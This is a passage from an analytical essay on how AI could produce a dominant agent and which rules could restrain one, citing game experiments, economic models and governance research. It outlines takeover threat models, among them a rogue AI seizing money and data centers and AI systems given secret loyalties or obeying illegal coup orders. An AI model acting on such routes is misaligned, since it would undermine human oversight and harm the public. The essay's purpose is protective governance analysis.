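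In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the separate agents' success rate from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5, above the coordinator's in both cases. The instructions told them to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. The improvement shows that much of the separate agents' original disadvantage came from unclear priorities and poor follow-through. It doesn't show that separate agents are better than a coordinator, because the coordinator did not get these instructions.

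Giving one agent more power also did not fix the group orders. An agent could place an order before reading another user's message. When the researchers reran failed cases and let only a leader place the order, the group did no better than in an ordinary rerun. When they instead blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed cases and 62% of Sonnet 5's succeeded, compared with 46% and 30% in ordinary reruns.

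## Could AI produce such an agent?

Borah's rules made SovSim's kings dominant. Outside a game, an agent has to win that position against rivals. AI could help four kinds of agent do this: an AI system with its own goals, a company, a state, or a small group inside a company or state.

### Four candidates

An AI system pursuing goals that nobody gave it would control whatever it could reach, such as bank accounts, weapons or data centers. Arbel and colleagues point out that it would need money, energy and computing power whatever its goals were. It might have no stake in human welfare. But until machines can run power plants and chip factories, it would need people to keep its hardware working, and the owners of that hardware could switch it off. Arbel and colleagues also expect other AI agents to resist a takeover if many AI-run businesses profit from trade and would lose by it. But each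 business would prefer to leave the resisting to the others, and copies of the rogue system might share its goals.

If the agent were an AI company, it would control a product that others depend on. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which only one company makes AI. That company charges more than competing companies would, so businesses use less AI and total output is lower. Workers whose jobs AI can do lose less, because AI replaces them more slowly. The company has a stake in its customers' prosperity because its profit depends on their ability to pay. Customers can switch to a rival if there is one, and governments can tax or regulate the company. Suppliers also have power over it. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave,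 and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Any of these suppliers could in principle cut off access.

A state would control an army, police and courts, and could take over companies in its territory. Because it collects taxes, it has a stake in its citizens' earnings for as long as they have any income, but it has much less interest in foreigners. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates a country that imports its AI. The country pays license fees abroad, and foreigners end up owning about 70% of its capital, even with the fees held at about an eighth of output. Citizens can resist a state by voting or rebelling, and other states can resist it with their own armies.

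A small group, such as a president's inner circle or a few executives, would take over whatever its organization controls, but its share of any national loss could be far smaller than the organization's. If a company bears 10% of any national loss and the group owns 2% of the company, the group bears 0.2%. By the condition b > sL, the group gains from taking a dollar even when this costs the country almost $500. The subordinates who would have to carry out the group's orders are the people best placed to stop it.

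### Seizing power with fewer helpers

A coup now needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to process orders and technicians to keep communications running, and any of them may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove this obstacle.

The process could start innocently, with a government or company replacing staff because AI is cheaper. The new systems might obey whoever is at the top. Or someone involved in building them might give them a secret loyalty, which could spread into the armed forces as they adopted the systems. A group with exclusive access to the best models could also use them to plan, break into computer networks and design weapons. By the time the group acted openly, too few people might be left in important posts to stop it.

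Suppose a coup needs 100 people to obey, and each independently has a 95% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is 0.6%. It rises to 8% if obedient AI systems replace 50 of them, and to 60% if they replace 90. Real people watch what their colleagues do, so their choices aren't independent, but the example shows why the last few replacements may matter most.

This route assumes that AI systems hold key posts and obey illegal orders. An army that uses AI for logistics but keeps people in control of its weapons still depends on those people. AI systems that reliably refused illegal orders could make a coup harder than it is today. The plotters would also have to trust the systems to hand power back, since an AI with its own goals could end up in charge instead.

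### Research that speeds itself up

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how AI could lead to such an agent by speeding up technological progress. AI learns to do the work of researchers, including AI researchers. Better AI then does more and better research, which improves AI further. It also does research in other fields, from medicine to weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

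Their argument rests on growth rates. Humanity's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive work grows more than 500 times as fast. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. If AI did 1% as much research as people and its effort grew tenfold a year, it would match people after two years and do 100 times as much after four.

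Faster research doesn't by itself create a dominant agent, because everyone could speed up together. The leader has to widen its lead, or gain enough from a short lead to make it permanent. If research sped up so much that a century of progress took a decade, a follower that stayed three months behind would lack what now takes two and a half years to achieve. That same delay might then be enough for the leader to have a weapon the follower can't defend against.

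The leader would still have to build the weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to speed up most in fields that rely mainly on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and less in fields where experiments are slow or expensive. So the key assumption is that the leader can turn ideas into physical or political power before anyone copies them.

### Wealth that compounds

If every agent reinvests its income and earns the same return, all of them get richer but their shares of total wealth don't change. Compounding concentrates wealth only if some agents keep earning or saving at a higher rate. An agent that starts with 10% of all wealth and earns 10% a year, while everyone else earns 5%, owns half after about 47 years.

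Wossnig's simulation includes persistent differences of this sort between households. Without redistributive taxes, the richest 1% end up with about 24% of household wealth, and the Gini coefficient settles at about 0.63. This is very unequal, roughly the level in rich countries today, but far from one agent owning everything. That is partly because people in the model die and poorer newcomers replace them. A company or an AI system need not die, so its advantage could last longer.

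*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a faster process, in which AI takes over all human labor at once and richer households get more of the AI workers. Each household's share of these workers is proportional to its wealth raised to a power λ. For four households that hold 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% of the wealth when AI arrives, the formula gives the following results.

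| λ | Richest agent's share of AI labor | Each other agent's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 57% | 14% |
| 4 | 84% | 5% |

The households in Maresca's model foresee this and save more to be richer than the others when AI arrives. But everyone does the same, so nobody gets ahead, and they all give up consumption for nothing. With λ at 1, this competition raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. The competition is a social dilemma like the token game, and it lowers welfare before any dominant agent exists.

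The model's main assumption is that the amount of AI labor is fixed, so a household that misses its share can't have more produced. But companies can increase the amount by building more data centers. Wealth held when AI arrives would matter as much as Maresca supposes only if something else stayed scarce, such as land, electricity or permission to run the best models.

### Stronger and weaker AI agents

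Even without a coup or a sudden leap in research, some people's AI agents will be better than others'. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish between having an agent at all, having a good one and having many. These advantages multiply, so a firm that can afford 100 times as many agents as another, each working four times as fast, gets 400 times as much work done.

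Rich people have always been able to hire more help, but employees have interests of their own and can quit. AI agents may have no interests of their own and may not quit. Hammond and colleagues add that software is easy to copy, so one expensive training run can supply millions of agents.

Sharp and colleagues also describe how an early lead can grow. A large firm can use its private data to build better agents, which attract more users and bring in more data. Owners of payment systems, databases and cloud services can decide whose agents may use them. But for many tasks a slightly better agent adds little, and cheap agents could help weaker parties compare prices, find deceptive terms or fill in benefit claims.

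A "good enough" agent is sufficient for some tasks but not others. An agent that fills in a tax form correctly is just as useful if somebody else has a better agent. But in a negotiation or a cyberattack, the outcome depends on which side's agent is stronger, so a cheap agent may lose even if it improves every year.

Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion among the ways AI agents could come into conflict, and connect both with the ability to make binding commitments. That ability would solve some of the problems that keep rulers and subjects from making deals. It could also make threats more effective, because a victim can't win by holding out against an AI agent that has provably bound itself never to back down.

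### How concentrated AI is now

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that the developers of leading models together probably used less than half of the world total then, with OpenAI using 10–15%, though the developers' combined share may grow a lot within a few years.

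It matters a great deal whether five companies own most of the hardware or only one does. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a standard model in which the market power of equal-sized firms is 1 divided by their number. Going from one firm to five lowers it from 1 to 0.2, while going from ten to 25 lowers it only from 0.1 to 0.04. The model assumes the firms don't coordinate. A government that could direct all five would control most of the world's AI computing power, so the ownership figures make a dominant state seem more likely than a dominant company.

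Chip production is even more concentrated. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes near-monopolies at TSMC, which makes advanced chips, and ASML, which makes the machines for printing them. Neither develops leading AI models, but each could hold back a company or state that did. TSMC is based in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, so no single country has the whole supply chain.

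The gap between the leader and everyone else is small for now. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Users can access closed models only through the developer. The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* estimated the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. These comparisons also leave out any stronger models that companies haven't released.

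Falling prices are also some evidence against a dominant agent, because they put useful AI within reach of far more people. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens (word fragments) for GPT-5 in August 2025, an eighth of what its weaker predecessor, o3, had cost earlier that year. But a firm with 100 times its rival's budget can still buy 100 times as much, so cheaper AI gives everyone more without changing these ratios.

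OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, according to Epoch AI, and this trend points towards dominance. But once the leading developers use most of the world's supply, their computing power can't grow much faster than chip production.

In these figures, several strong companies, mostly in one country, lead with followers close behind, and no single company is pulling away from the rest.

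### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Competition may not last if AI is a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂). Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, see features of a natural monopoly in AI. Like a railroad, an AI model is expensive to build and cheap to use. Like a social network, it might improve as more people use it, because their conversations become training data.

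Goldstein and Salib disagree, based on a comparison of training costs with the size of the market. By their rough figures, training a model like GPT-5 costs $1 billion, and serving its users costs about $5 billion and brings in more than $10 billion. If two firms each trained such a model and split the customers, the total cost would be $7 billion instead of $6 billion. One firm would be cheaper, so AI fits the formal definition of a natural monopoly in this example, but the saving is too small to keep a rival out.

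Goldstein and Salib also argue that followers can enter the market cheaply, which would make a monopoly hard to keep. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model for just over $5 million, though that figure excluded the cost of the research that made it possible. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train could be matched two years later for $125 million.

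They say data from a large user base matters less than good engineering, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practice on problems in virtual environments. Customers also have different tastes, and many pay for more than one model. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the key invention behind today's language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

Some of this is open to dispute. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training models directly on user feedback, which would restore the advantage of having many users. Korinek and Vipra worry in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that one firm could come to dominate the market, and that firms could gain power by owning several stages of production. Goldstein and Salib agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing look more concentrated,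 and that a monopolist there could capture much of the gain from AI.

A more serious reply is that a temporary lead could still be dangerous, even though companies will keep competing for customers and, as Goldstein and Salib's argument shows, high prices won't last long. A company or government that wants power may need only one period of superiority, if it can use those months to disable its rivals or seize a state. Followers catch up partly because leaders publish ideas and sell access to their models. A developer that kept its best model for its own research would give them less to copy, and its lead would become more valuable as progress sped up.

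This reply depends on the leader acting in time, and nobody has shown that a lead of a few months would be enough. Still, the reply shows that the price of AI and the number of companies selling it are incomplete measures of safety. Goldstein and Salib argue well against a lasting monopoly on AI models, but they don't rule out a brief lead with lasting effects.

### When damage becomes permanent

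A dominant agent that takes too much usually leaves something the others can rebuild from. But some resources, like SovSim's pool, can't recover once they fall below a minimum. If an agent takes $96 of the pool's $120, the rest can grow back within three rounds, but if it takes $111, the pool never recovers. In real life, the agent may not know what the minimum is until the resource has fallen below it.

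Skills and institutions can have thresholds too. A country that replaces its judges, engineers and officers with AI can reverse the decision while those people still remember how to do their jobs. If it trained no new ones for a generation, it would have nobody left who could teach the work.

The dominant agent's position can also become permanent. A ruler with a 5% chance of losing power each year reigns for 20 years on average, and one with a 0.1% chance reigns for 1,000. If misrule wastes a tenth of a country's output, the country loses two years' worth of output over the shorter reign and 100 over the longer one. Rulers have usually lost power because they died, their supporters deserted them, their subjects rebelled or a foreign army defeated them. An AI system doesn't grow old, AI soldiers may not desert, surveillance could prevent rebellions, and a single world power would have no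 foreign armies to face.

Olson's theory offers some hope, since a ruler that expects to stay in power for centuries has good reason to protect whatever it will need. But people are safe under such a ruler only if it will need them or cares about them for other reasons.

Speed makes it harder to stop an agent before it reaches that point. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Elections and court cases would still take as long as they do now, so a two-year lawsuit against a dominant company would end after 20 years' worth of technological change.

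Waiting for better AI to solve the problem is risky. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements to share power are possible only before rapid AI progress begins. As long as nobody knows who will lead, each side may accept limits on the winner because it might lose. Once one side is clearly ahead, it has less reason to agree.

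## Rules that restrain a dominant agent

An agreement to share power needs rules that still work once one side is ahead. Such rules can limit what a dominant agent can do, make it bear more of the damage it causes, or help the subordinate agents resist.

### Caps on extraction

The most direct remedy is to limit how much anyone may take. In the token game, a ten-token cap turns a king into a boss, and bosses did much less damage than kings, both among people and among AI agents.

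A cap on what agents take has to shrink with the resource. Suppose SovSim's four agents may take a combined $60 a round. If the pool is full at $120, the remaining $60 doubles and refills it. But if a bad round leaves only $90, they take $60, and the remaining $30 doubles to $60, all of which they take in the next round. If the cap were instead one third of the pool, they would take $30 of the $90, and the remaining $60 would double to refill the pool.

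Voluntary restraint is a poor substitute for enforced rules. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn that an organization whose AI agents hold back will quickly lose out to those whose agents don't. They want whoever runs the shared system to enforce quotas or prices, and to slow or pause all use when total use passes a threshold. They would keep the threshold secret so that agents can't plan around it, though secrecy also makes it harder to check that the operator treats everyone alike.

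A dominant agent can get around a cap by posing as many agents. On Moltbook, a social network with more than 1.5 million AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners, according to Reid and colleagues. A cap therefore has to apply to the person or company behind the agents, which requires a reliable way to identify them.

### Shared decisions and verified information

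Requiring someone else's consent also limits control. A king gains only 25 cents from each token he takes. If he needs the consent of another agent that also owns a quarter of the pool, he has to pay that agent at least 75 cents to cover its loss, so he doesn't take the token. A veto therefore works best when it is held by those who would bear much of the loss.

The king can defeat this rule by choosing or threatening the veto holders. Veto holders may also block useful projects to demand payment. Clague and colleagues' study of autocrats offers some evidence for dividing authority. Where the legislature had some power, the safety of property depended less on how long the ruler had been in office. But countries with stronger legislatures also differ in other ways that might explain this.

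Caps and vetoes are hard to apply if only the dominant agent knows how much of the resource is left. Reid and colleagues suggest shared logs that nobody can secretly alter, with each organization signing the record of what its own agents did. As they note, a signature proves only that the organization vouched for the record, not that the action happened. Someone independent therefore still has to measure the resource.

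Accurate information also achieves little without a way to act on it, which SovSim's peasants lacked.

### Giving the dominant agent more to lose

The subordinate agents can also offer the dominant agent a larger share of the pool. In the token game, a king entitled to more than a third of the pool leaves it alone, so offering him just over a third is enough, and each of the others gets almost $26.67 instead of nothing. This protects the pool by rewarding the agent that threatens it, which many people would consider unfair.

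The deal also lasts only while the king keeps his share. A founder can use dual-class stock or a pyramid to sell the public the rights to most of a company's profits and still keep the votes. A rule that ties votes to ownership prevents this, because anyone who sells shares also gives up control.

Giving shares to the subordinate agents, by contrast, provides them with an income but can make the controller more willing to sacrifice the company's value for private benefit. Suppose a controller who owns half of an AI company gives the public 20% of the company as nonvoting stock, which reduces the controller's stake to 30%. By Bebchuk and colleagues' formula, the controller will now tolerate a loss of up to $2.33 in the company's value for each dollar of private benefit, instead of $1. Voting shares would also give the public some say in the decision.

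### Charging for the damage

Charging an agent for the losses it causes others can make it take them into account. Each token the king takes costs the others $2.25. If he has to pay them that amount, he bears the pool's whole $3 loss. Taking a token then leaves him $2 worse off instead of 25 cents better off, so he leaves the pool alone.

In general, an agent with stake s already bears sL of the loss and now pays for the remaining (1 − s)L. It goes ahead only if

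b > sL + (1 − s)L = L,

which means that its gain exceeds the whole loss.

A charge of 26 cents would have stopped this king, but not an agent that gains $2.50 from each token, even though that also wastes value. A charge equal to the full damage stops both, and it still allows an agent to proceed if it needs the token badly enough to gain $4. To set this charge, the authorities have to know the size of the damage but not what the agent gains.

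A charge for damage is hard to set because the damage is often difficult to measure, and the agent that causes it may have the best data and a reason to understate it. A charge also has little effect beyond what the agent can pay. A company with $10 million loses no more from causing $1 billion of damage than from causing $10 million. Requiring insurance or a deposit in advance can help. A charge doesn't restrain a king who controls the treasury, because he pays it to himself.

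In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose this kind of liability for AI developers. They would presume a developer partly responsible when someone uses its system to cause serious harm, such as by building a weapon of mass destruction. They doubt that licensing would work as well, because the best safeguards can change every year and most government agencies lack the expertise to keep up. However, a large enough disaster would cost more than any developer could pay in damages.

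### Monitoring and graduated sanctions

The users of a resource can also punish overuse themselves. Elinor Ostrom studied irrigation systems, inshore fisheries, alpine pastures and forests, many of them managed by their users for centuries. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the principles she found that lasting systems tended to follow and failed ones tended to violate.

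The resource systems that lasted followed eight principles. They had clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions, and inexpensive ways to settle disputes. Users could help change the rules. Monitors watched both the resource and the people using it, and penalties depended on how serious the offense was. Higher authorities accepted the users' right to organize, and large systems had several layers of management. This evidence comes from comparing cases, so it doesn't show how much each principle contributes.

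Monitoring and penalties can partly replace each other. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) gives the condition for a penalty to deter cheating as

γS > T − R,

where γ is the chance of detection, S is the penalty, and T − R is what an agent gains by cheating while the others cooperate. An ordinary agent in the token game gains $2.50 by taking ten tokens. If monitors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must be above $5, but if they catch everyone, anything above $2.50 is enough.

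If a king gains $10 by emptying the pool and has a 50% chance of being caught, only a penalty of more than $20 would deter him. Penalties that deter ordinary users may be too small to stop him. He may also hire the monitors or forbid the users to meet. The users' right to organize is therefore especially important under a dominant agent, and *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) notes that every higher level of government has to recognize it.

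Sanctions have to work differently for AI agents, since some keep no memory from one task to the next and can't learn from a penalty. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes penalties that deter the agents and operators who respond to them and contain the rest, for example by limiting how often an agent may act. An agent with a software bug would go into quarantine first. *Governance by Design* (2026) points out that Ostrom's principles assume a community with stable shared values, which a society of AI agents may not have.

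### The right to leave

A dominant agent can take less from people who can go elsewhere. If a worker produces 20 and could earn 12 in another job, the employer can keep at most 8 without losing the worker. If a competitor offers 15, the employer can keep at most 5. Antitrust law helps preserve such alternatives by blocking some mergers and some contracts that shut out competitors. A dominant company may still make leaving difficult, for instance by limiting customers' ability to take their data with them.

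People can't leave a shared climate, and even where they can leave, leaving doesn't protect the resource itself. When fishing crews move away from a lake, they escape low wages, but the people most likely to object to overfishing are gone.

### Mediators for AI agents

Anyone who deploys an AI agent chooses its model, tools and instructions, and these choices affect other people's agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue in *Position* that a mediator, such as the platform where the agents meet, should influence these choices for the common good.

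In the main example, two agents negotiate a contract. Each agent's owner can choose an expensive or a cheap model, and the second owner can also add a market-price tool that strengthens its agent's bargaining position. Without a mediator, both owners choose the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. If a mediator bans the tool, they earn 4.62 and 3.85, so the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47.

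The second owner gains only 0.05 from using the tool, while the first loses 0.72, so a charge of 0.72 for using it would work as well as the ban. The ban leaves the second owner slightly worse off, but the first could compensate the second and still be much better off.

A mediator can sometimes change behavior by promising a payment it never has to make. Suppose two owners prefer different message formats for their agents. If the formats match, the owner who prefers that format earns 5 and the other earns 3. If they don't match, each loses 2. The mediator promises to pay the first owner 6 if it uses its preferred format and the second owner doesn't. That format is now the first owner's best choice whatever the second does, so the second adopts it too. The mediator could instead toss a coin to choose a format and recommend it to both, for an average of 4 each.

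Bans work only if the mediator controls the tools, and payments require a way to bill people. Open-source systems often lack both. Madmon and Tennenholtz also consider the objection that a dominant platform might lose from mediation, and suggest the mediator could require that nobody end up worse off. In the token game, this would guarantee the king the $40 he can get by emptying the pool. The others would share the remaining $80, but the king would be rewarded with extra money for his ability to do damage.

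Reid and colleagues describe how some AI agents could become dominant on the open internet, where no mediator exists. More capable agents may get better deals, earn more and buy more computing power, which makes them even more capable. An agent with a good reputation attracts more business, which improves its reputation further. Taxes, ceilings or redistribution could counter this and would be easiest to apply to things a network already records, such as reputation scores.

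Before anyone could restrain a dominant agent, someone would have to notice the concentration. A marketplace operator can see who deals with whom, but nobody can see this across the open internet, and Reid and colleagues treat detection as an unsolved problem. They make no policy recommendations, but they say that monitoring systems and emergency brakes are cheaper to build before large numbers of agents are operating.

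### When favoring one agent leaves nothing to share

A mediator also has to decide how much each agent's payoff counts. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that taxes some agents to pay others, keeps no money and must leave nobody worse off than before. The paper reports an "agent priority paradox," in which giving one agent too much weight leaves no surplus for anyone.

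Suppose two agents earn 10 each, and the regulator can choose between two plans. The regulator scores each plan by the weighted average of the agents' payoffs before taxes and subsidies.

| Plan | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total | Score with equal weights | Score with 80% on agent 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 16 | 14 | 30 | 15 | 15.6 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 16 |

If the regulator weights both agents equally, it chooses plan A, and the agents have 10 more to share than before. If it puts 80% of the weight on agent 1, it chooses plan B. But agent 2 must not lose, so agent 1 has to give it 10, which leaves both agents with what they had at the start. Under plan A, agent 1 could have had up to 20.

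In Yan and colleagues' two-agent example, the agents have 8 units to share when their weights are equal, and none once the second agent has more than about 71% of the weight. In their simulation of three firms that share research, the weights had to be more equal when the firms depended more on one another.

The weights are the regulator's priorities, so the result doesn't show that an agent's power destroys the surplus. The paradox also depends on scoring payoffs before taxes and subsidies. A regulator that scored them afterward would choose plan A and give the surplus to agent 1. A regulator that wants to favor an agent should usually pick the plan with the largest total and use payments to favor that agent.

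Whose welfare the regulator measures also matters. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulated markets, four firms raised their prices under the mechanism and earned the same as before. Customers paid more, but the regulator's measure of welfare included only the firms.

### Bargaining with information and computing power

People whose work AI can replace will need something other than their labor to bargain with. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) suggests they use information. Journalists, researchers and artists would pool their work, and an organization they trust would negotiate with AI companies over payment and permitted uses. Members would also try to stop companies from training on their work without a deal.

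Suppose an AI company earns 100 with new work from 1,000 writers and 60 without it. The company would hardly notice if one writer withdrew, but together the writers can bargain over the difference of 40.

Such a workers' group might break antitrust law, so Vincent and colleagues want regulators to state clearly that it is legal. They doubt that ordinary regulation would be enough, because AI companies have political influence and countries struggle to coordinate. They also doubt that freely available models would spread power widely, since profiting from them may take a lot of capital. They acknowledge that the group could itself become a harmful cartel.

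The proposal's logic is plausible, but there is little evidence for it yet. Each member could gain by making a separate deal. The writers' bargaining power also lasts only while AI companies need new human work, and the companies might manage with older material or text from other AI systems.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes giving citizens computing power that they can withhold. An economy that no longer needs workers would still need chips, so withholding computing power could partly replace the right to strike. If citizens controlled 60% of a country's computing power and half of them withheld their shares, the country would lose 30% of its computing capacity.

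The threat would weaken if poorer citizens signed long rental contracts, or if the dominant agent built data centers outside the scheme. Citizens would also need real control over whether the chips run. If the government or the manufacturer could override their decision, citizens would receive an income but have no power to resist.

### Can dispersing power make things worse?

Breaking up a dominant agent can remove the large stake that gave it a reason to hold back. A king with a 40% share of the token pool takes nothing from it. If two agents with 20% each replace him, each loses only 60 cents by taking a $1 token, so both take as much as they can. Similarly, many boats can empty a fishery that a sole owner would have preserved.

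Competition can make AI development less safe. Hendrycks and colleagues note that testing and improving safeguards takes computing power that could speed up development, so states in a race may neglect this work. Antitrust enforcement may also discourage investment. Vincent and colleagues cite a 2004 US Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Antonin Scalia made this argument about communications networks.

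Rivalry may stop one state from dominating the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that aggressively pursued dominance through AI would face sabotage by its rivals, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. Deterrence depends on rivals noticing the attempt in time, and a mistake could start a war. They therefore recommend giving clear warnings before escalation, being more open about data centers, and building them far from cities. Even if the threat of sabotage deters states, it doesn't protect citizens from their own government.

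These dangers are a good argument against simply dividing a dominant agent into competing parts, but a weaker one against sharing control. A fishery can have a single catch limit that many people vote on, which prevents boats from racing each other and one owner from emptying the lake. If a breakup is necessary, it should come with a cap or a charge. In the token game, charging each of the two smaller agents $2.40 per token for the damage to others would lead both to leave the pool alone.

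### Restraining the enforcer

An enforcer strong enough to stop a dominant agent may be strong enough to take its place. One safeguard is to separate the power to punish from the power to take resources. An official who keeps the fines has a reason to invent offenses, but this reason disappears if the money goes to all users equally. This fits the experiments in which strong punishers, who could not keep what their victims lost, did less harm than kings.

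Enforcers must also be accountable. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes Ostrom's monitoring principle as including accountability to the users. Farmers can see whether a canal inspector is doing the job, but users of an AI platform may be unable to judge its operator. In one of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, the platform knows what customers want and decides how much to tell the agents' owners. It uses this advantage to keep the agents both useful and varied, but a selfish platform could use it for its own benefit, as SovSim's kings did when they misreported the pool. Madmon and Tennenholtz recommend that mediators explain their decisions, which helps only if outsiders can check the explanations.

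If the enforcer is an AI system, its goals matter too. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest training AI systems on preferences that a citizens' assembly has voted for. The assembly would also need the power to inspect and replace the system. Otherwise, whoever controls the training could ignore the vote.

Dividing enforcement among several bodies makes it harder to capture. One could measure the resource, another set the limits and a third impose penalties. If a dominant agent has an independent 20% chance of capturing each body, its chance of capturing all three is 0.8%. But if one person appoints all three heads, capturing that person may be enough.

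Three bodies may also be too slow to stop an agent that can empty a pool in one move. Each could be allowed to order a short pause, which would end automatically unless the other two agreed to extend it.
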